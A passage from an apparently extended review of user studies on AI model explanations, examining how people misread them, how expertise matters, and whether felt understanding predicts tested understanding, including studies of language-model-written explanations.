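People can also misread plain tables. After their think-aloud sessions, Bo and colleagues ran an online experiment in which people had to pass a test on interpreting and using the table's multipliers before they could continue. Of the 496 people who took the test, 336 (68%) failed. Some may have been careless rather than confused, but the main results come from the third who passed.

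Among the 160 who passed, those with the global explanation in front of them misestimated the AI's price by $145,000 on average, and the rest by $66,000. The global explanation was less accurate, but this probably doesn't account for the whole gap, because copying its estimates would have produced an average error of roughly $80,000 on the mix of houses in the test. Participants may have increased their error by trying to correct an explanation they knew to be rough.

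Two of the other explanations used the same division into smaller and larger houses. One gave two complete sets of multipliers, while the "incremental" version gave one set and showed what to add for larger houses. People predicted the AI about equally well with either, but took less time with the incremental one. For the sofa rule, this suggests stating the general tendency first and adding an exception, such as what the model does when there is also a bed.

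### Differences between experts and beginners

People who know machine learning can still misread explanations. Kaur and colleagues followed their 11 sessions with a survey of 197 data scientists and found that many trusted the tools too much. Some found it reassuring that a tool was publicly available or that it produced charts at all. Participants leaned towards deploying the model even after noticing something suspicious, and even when the researchers had deliberately made the explanations nonsensical. More experienced data scientists did this less.

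Panigrahi and colleagues recruited six people for each combination of high or low expertise in machine learning and in birdwatching. Five of the six with low expertise in both found the editing tool confusing, compared with seven of the other 18. If expertise made no difference, chance would produce at least this much excess confusion among the beginners about 8% of the time, so the result is suggestive at best. The beginners also may not have been typical, because people who said they knew the basics of machine learning could still count as having low expertise, and all the participants had a university or research affiliation.

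Knowing the subject can help people notice an implausible pattern, but it can also give them more beliefs to put in its place, as when the mushroom experts in Kraków relied on biology instead of the charts. Everyday familiarity with a subject may not help much with odd patterns. Qu and colleagues recruited only people who had experience of shopping online and writing reviews, and without help these participants still did no better than guessing.

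Experts may also simplify an explanation on purpose. Hohman and colleagues watched 12 professional data scientists use Gamut and found that they adapted explanations to their audience, often weighing simplicity against completeness. A data scientist asked to explain the sofa rule to a friend might say "it goes by sofas" while knowing that the model doesn't need a sofa. The interviewer should ask the data scientist how they would explain the rule to a colleague before coding the answer as a misreading.

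## Whether people who feel they understand do better on tests

Someone who reads the rule "if sofa then living room" as "only if" has a clear but wrong idea of what it says. Their felt understanding (how well they say they understand) is high, but their tested understanding (how well they answer questions with known answers) is low. Many studies measure only felt understanding, so it matters whether it predicts tested understanding.

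In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how something works in more detail than they do. You may feel sure that you know how a zip works until you have to describe how the teeth lock together. When people try to explain, they notice the gaps and rate their own understanding lower. Chromik and colleagues applied the idea to explanations of models in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021).

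### Rating, testing and rating again

Researchers can look for the illusion by asking participants to rate their understanding before and after a test. With the sofa rule, participants first rate from 1 to 7 how well they could explain what the rule shows about the model. They then explain it and answer the scored questions, without learning whether they were right, and rate themselves again. If someone's rating drops from 6 to 4, the test probably revealed gaps they hadn't noticed.

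People's ratings of their own understanding might also drop after a test because tests make them tired or modest. A second group could spend the same time on an unrelated task before rating again, which would show how much ratings fall without the test. If the drop comes from people noticing gaps in their understanding, it should be larger among those who answered badly. But a scope question can teach people something, so a participant may rate their understanding lower even though it has improved.

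The rating and the test have to be about the same thing. "I understand how the model works" is a poor statement to use with the sofa rule, because people who have seen only that rule should disagree with the statement even if they understand the rule.

Even with a good statement, a single total can hide what is going on. Suppose 40 people rate their understanding of the sofa rule, then answer one reading question and one scope question:

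| | Reading question right | Scope question right |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people who rated themselves 5 or higher | 20 (83%) | 8 (33%) |
| 16 people who rated themselves lower | 8 (50%) | 8 (50%) |

In this invented example, the confident people got 58% right across the two questions and the others got 50%, so confidence and performance seem slightly related overall, even though the confident people did worse on the scope question. Similarly, in a 2023 experiment by Xuan and colleagues, higher confidence went with correct answers only for stated information.

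### Long explanations that people liked

In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) collected ratings and test answers from the same people. They recruited 50 people online and analysed the answers of 49. Participants read about patients whom a decision tree had classified as being at high or low risk of heart disease. A local explanation gave the one rule that applied to the patient. A global explanation listed every rule that led to "high risk" and indicated which one the patient met. The study used one explanation of each type from a small tree and one from a larger tree.

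After each explanation, participants rated how far they agreed with several statements, including that they understood how the model would behave for another patient. They also marked which features, such as smoking or body mass index, mattered to the model. The error is the share of features they marked wrongly:

**error = (number of features where the participant's answer differs from the key) / (total number of features)**

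| Explanation | Felt understanding (0 to 1) | Error (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Local, small tree | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Local, larger tree | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Global, small tree | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Global, larger tree | 0.74 | 0.30 |

The explanation with the highest rating also had the most errors. The differences in ratings could be due to chance, but the differences in error between local and global explanations were too large for that. Participants found the global explanations much wordier. Sivaprasad and colleagues report that a considerable number of participants still preferred them without fully understanding them.

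However, the scoring exaggerates the contrast. The answer key for a local explanation contained the features in the patient's own rule, but the key for a global explanation contained every feature in the tree. A participant who read the whole list, found the patient's rule and marked only its features would lose points for a sensible answer. Each explanation also came from a different tree, which may account for some of the difference.

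Some errors came from the wording. A rule might say that a patient's risk was high "even if" they were not a heavy smoker, which meant the tree had checked their smoking. In the scenarios with larger trees, about half or more of the participants left out features introduced this way. They may have taken "even if" to mean that the feature didn't matter, as it often does in conversation. Others picked the wrong one of several cholesterol features.

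Sivaprasad and colleagues find it puzzling that people rated the global explanations so highly. I would be just as puzzled if the local ratings were right, because the statement was about a different patient.

A local explanation gives one rule and doesn't cover patients who don't meet it, yet participants felt almost as sure about those patients as when they had the full list. Participants may therefore have been more overconfident in their local ratings than in their global ones.

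The averages also don't show whether the people who felt they understood did better. Sivaprasad and colleagues come closest to showing this. They used a clustering algorithm to sort participants into three groups. Eleven people preferred local explanations, 22 rated global ones highest but had no strong preference, and 16 strongly preferred global ones. On global explanations, the group of 16 made fewer errors than the group of 22. This suggests that people who feel they understand an explanation may do better with it than people who don't, even if the explanations with the highest ratings don't produce the fewest errors. But the evidence is weak because the algorithm used both the ratings and the errors to form the groups.

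### Whether global explanations help at all

If a global explanation doesn't improve people's answers, any feeling of understanding it produces is misplaced. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Best of both worlds* with 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners. Participants looked at 40 photographs and predicted whether an image classifier would label each one "zebra". All received basic information about the classifier, including some training images and three sample predictions. One group received no explanation. Another saw a global explanation, a set of charts showing how strongly concepts such as "striped", "horse shape" and "savannah" influenced the model's zebra score across many photographs. A third saw these charts and a local version for each photograph.

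Average accuracy was 0.69 with no explanation, 0.65 with the global explanation and 0.82 with both kinds. Schrouff and colleagues say the global explanation might have slightly reduced accuracy, but the published figures leave some doubt. They divide the photographs into those the model classified correctly, those it got wrong and those on which people disagreed. The group without an explanation averaged 0.66, 0.68 and 0.65 on these, all below its reported overall average of 0.69, which is impossible. If the overall figure is wrong, the first two groups had nearly the same accuracy.

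Schrouff and colleagues also warn that the task didn't suit global explanations. The questions were about particular photographs, many of them borderline, such as one of a cross between a zebra and a donkey. Someone can know that stripes generally count towards "zebra" without knowing whether this animal has enough of them. A test with more typical photographs, or with questions about the model's general tendencies, might have favoured the global explanation more.

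The gain from the local charts is hard to interpret for a different reason. Each chart was based on the model's output for the photograph in question. With one version of the method, a concept's score is simply:

**concept score = h(a) − h(a′)**

Here h(a) is the model's zebra score for the photograph, and h(a′) is its score after the researchers remove some of the concept from the model's internal representation. If h(a) is a probability close to zero, the concept score can't be much above zero either. For the zebra-donkey cross, all the concepts scored zero, and the model's answer was "not zebra". A participant could have learned to answer "not zebra" whenever the chart was flat, without learning anything about stripes. Hase and Bansal tried to avoid this kind of giveaway by testing people on new inputs. The study also had no group that saw only the local charts, so the global explanation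 may have added nothing to the 0.82.

Schrouff and colleagues measured performance rather than felt understanding. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) did the same in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, where they compared explanations with the simplest alternative, showing people what the model does. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals built from blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. In the training images, colour and block shape were also partly correlated with the type of animal, but background and posture were not.

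Sixt and colleagues could change one attribute at a time, so they could measure what the trained model relied on. Its prediction reversed 41.7% of the time when they changed the legs, 7.1% when they changed the colour, 3.9% for the block shape and 2.6% for the background. The last two figures are close, but changing the shape shifted the output in a fairly consistent direction, while changing the background shifted it either way.

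The study randomly assigned 240 people to one of three displays, each with 50 images, and kept 192 after removing those whose written answers suggested they had misunderstood the task or copied and pasted. The baseline display was a grid of images sorted by how sure the model was of its answer. The second showed rows of images gradually altered to change the model's answer. The third showed automatically discovered concepts, each as a row of images with highlighted regions. Participants then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the model.

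| Attribute | Images with predictions | Altered images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| Average | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Participants did far worse with the concepts than with the plain grid. They also did worse than guessing, which would average 50%, and worse than calling every attribute irrelevant, which would score 40%. Participants who were only confused should have scored near 50%, so many must have drawn definite but wrong conclusions. Their written reasons suggest that some went wrong because they expected the highlighting to cover only the relevant feature. The highlighted region often covered the whole animal, and an animal's colour, shape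 and posture are all in the same place.

This result applies to only one kind of concept display, and the display was fairly weak. The five concepts had correlations of only 0.21 to 0.34 with the model's output, so they told even a careful reader little about it. Sixt and colleagues had expected the concepts to do badly because highlighting can't separate features that overlap. A rule that names the feature, such as "if blue then Peeky", wouldn't have that problem, but nobody in the study saw one.

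Overall, people did not do significantly better with the altered images than with the grid. The altered images helped them notice the legs and the colour, but made them worse at judging the background, which changed very slightly from image to image. Twelve people noticed the change and concluded that the background mattered.

Across all three displays, many participants expected every image to support a hypothesis. One dismissed colour because there were blue animals of both kinds. Most people who reasoned like this missed the colour bias, while people who thought in terms of "more likely" handled exceptions better. Readers of the sofa rule also need to think in terms of likelihood, since 20 of the 200 sofa images don't follow it.

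### Explanations that language models put into words

Since these studies, researchers have increasingly used language models to turn charts and highlighted images into prose. Fluent prose could widen the gap between how well people feel they understand a model and how well they do on tests, because it is easier to read than a chart but may be no easier to check.

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application that displays three analyses of a language model's inner workings and uses a second model to describe each display in words. Eighteen computer science undergraduates used it for about an hour, rated each of its three pages and answered three multiple-choice questions per page, so the study measured both how well they felt they understood and how well they did on a test.

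Novices answered 95% of the questions correctly, people with intermediate experience 98% and experts 100%. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30 and not statistically significant. Eidt and Feldhus take this to suggest that the system lowered the barriers for people with little experience. But with 18 people, a correlation would need to be about 0.47 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. The questions may also have been too easy to reveal one, since novices averaged less than half a mistake in nine questions. Participants often relied on the facilitator for context, which could also have raised their scores, and Eidt and Feldhus describe no group that worked without the generated text.

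The correlation is with experience, so it doesn't show whether the students who felt they understood did better. Some evidence comes from one page, where students gave the heatmap the lowest rating for ease of use. Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the heatmap confused them. Even if novices made all their mistakes on that page, though, they got 85% of its questions right. People can apparently find a display confusing and still answer questions about it correctly, at least when the questions are easy.

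In *LLEXICORP*, Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (2025) asked participants only for ratings. Their system explains single predictions of an image classifier. It finds the filters that contributed most, has a language model name what each one responds to, and combines the results into a short summary. Twenty-one volunteers judged the explanations of eight images by choosing "agree", "not sure" or "disagree". In 75% of their answers, they agreed that the summary helped them understand the prediction.

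One of the paper's examples shows why agreement may mean little. The classifier labelled a picture "cheeseburger", and one of the filters that contributed responds to what the language model called "wooden cylindrical objects arranged in parallel or patterns". The filter had responded to the French fries. According to the generated text, fries look like sticks and people often serve them with cheeseburgers. This may be true, but the language model added the link between fries and burgers from what it had learned about food. A volunteer who finds the explanation reasonable has judged only whether it makes sense, and hasn't tested whether the classifier would change its answer without the fries. Kůr and colleagues conclude that the results are promising for building trust, although none of their seven questions was about trust.

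Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, ran a larger and more careful experiment, but again collected only ratings. They showed 128 people seven explanation charts, four local and three global, with and without an explanatory text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. After each chart, participants rated statements, half about understanding ("I understand how the model works") and half about trust in the prediction. With the text, felt understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust from 3.76 to 4.01. The gains were similar for local and global charts. Fifty-three participants failed at least one check on attention or honesty, but excluding them hardly changed the results.

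Truss and colleagues then estimated how much of the gain in trust went along with the gain in felt understanding. The text raised felt understanding by 0.35 points, and each extra point of felt understanding went with 0.68 points more trust. The product, 0.24, is nearly all of the 0.26-point rise in trust. But participants who liked the page better with a text might have rated both statements higher, which would produce the same result. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't establish a cause, and that a logical-sounding text could create an illusion of understanding.

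Two features of the material make an illusion of understanding more likely. The instructions told the language model to mention any improvements in accuracy, and the text about a heatmap of a circuit board said that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. That gives readers a reason to trust the system even if they can't read the heatmap. The heatmap also had the largest gain in felt understanding, at 0.53 points.

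The statement about understanding was also too broad for the local charts. Participants gave their highest ratings, averaging 4.26, to a chart that explained a prediction of one person's job by highlighting words in their biography. Nobody can learn how a model works from one biography, so participants who agree that they have done so are making a scope error, yet their agreement counts as a success.

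### What ratings are good for

One argument for ratings is that people have to be willing to use an explanation before it can help them, and a test doesn't measure willingness. Participants paid to study a list of rules might answer perfectly, while other people would stop reading after a few lines. Ratings are also easy to collect, and they can point to problems that a test misses. In Kůr and colleagues' study, only 61% of answers agreed that the description matched the highlighted area, which suggests where to improve the system. Tests also depend on a sound answer key, as the decision-tree study showed.

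But people's willingness to use an explanation helps only if they read it correctly. If most people who consult the sofa rule wrongly think that the model needs a sofa, a clearer layout that doubles the number of people who consult it also doubles the number who make that mistake. Buçinca and colleagues found that most people preferred the explanations that left them worse at catching the AI's errors, so choosing a design by its ratings could favor the more harmful one.

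Asking people whether they understand also measures willingness only indirectly. It would be better to let participants decide whether to open the explanation, and record how often they do and how long they spend on it. Truss and colleagues recommend adding comprehension checks and error-detection tasks for high-stakes uses. These would be fairly simple to add to their design, since each participant already sees every chart with and without the text. A few scored questions per chart, including some whose answer is "cannot tell", would show whether the people whose ratings rose most also had the largest gains in score.

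Existing results are hard to combine because studies lack common measures. Ma (2024) notes in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of user studies written in 2022, that researchers measure the effects of explanations in different ways even when their design goals are similar. The studies here used questions about another patient, how the model works and whether a summary was helpful, and people could reasonably answer each differently.

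People can also be willing to use a model whose flaws they understand. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues asked participants whether a model was fit to deploy. Participants said it was, even when they knew it was biased.
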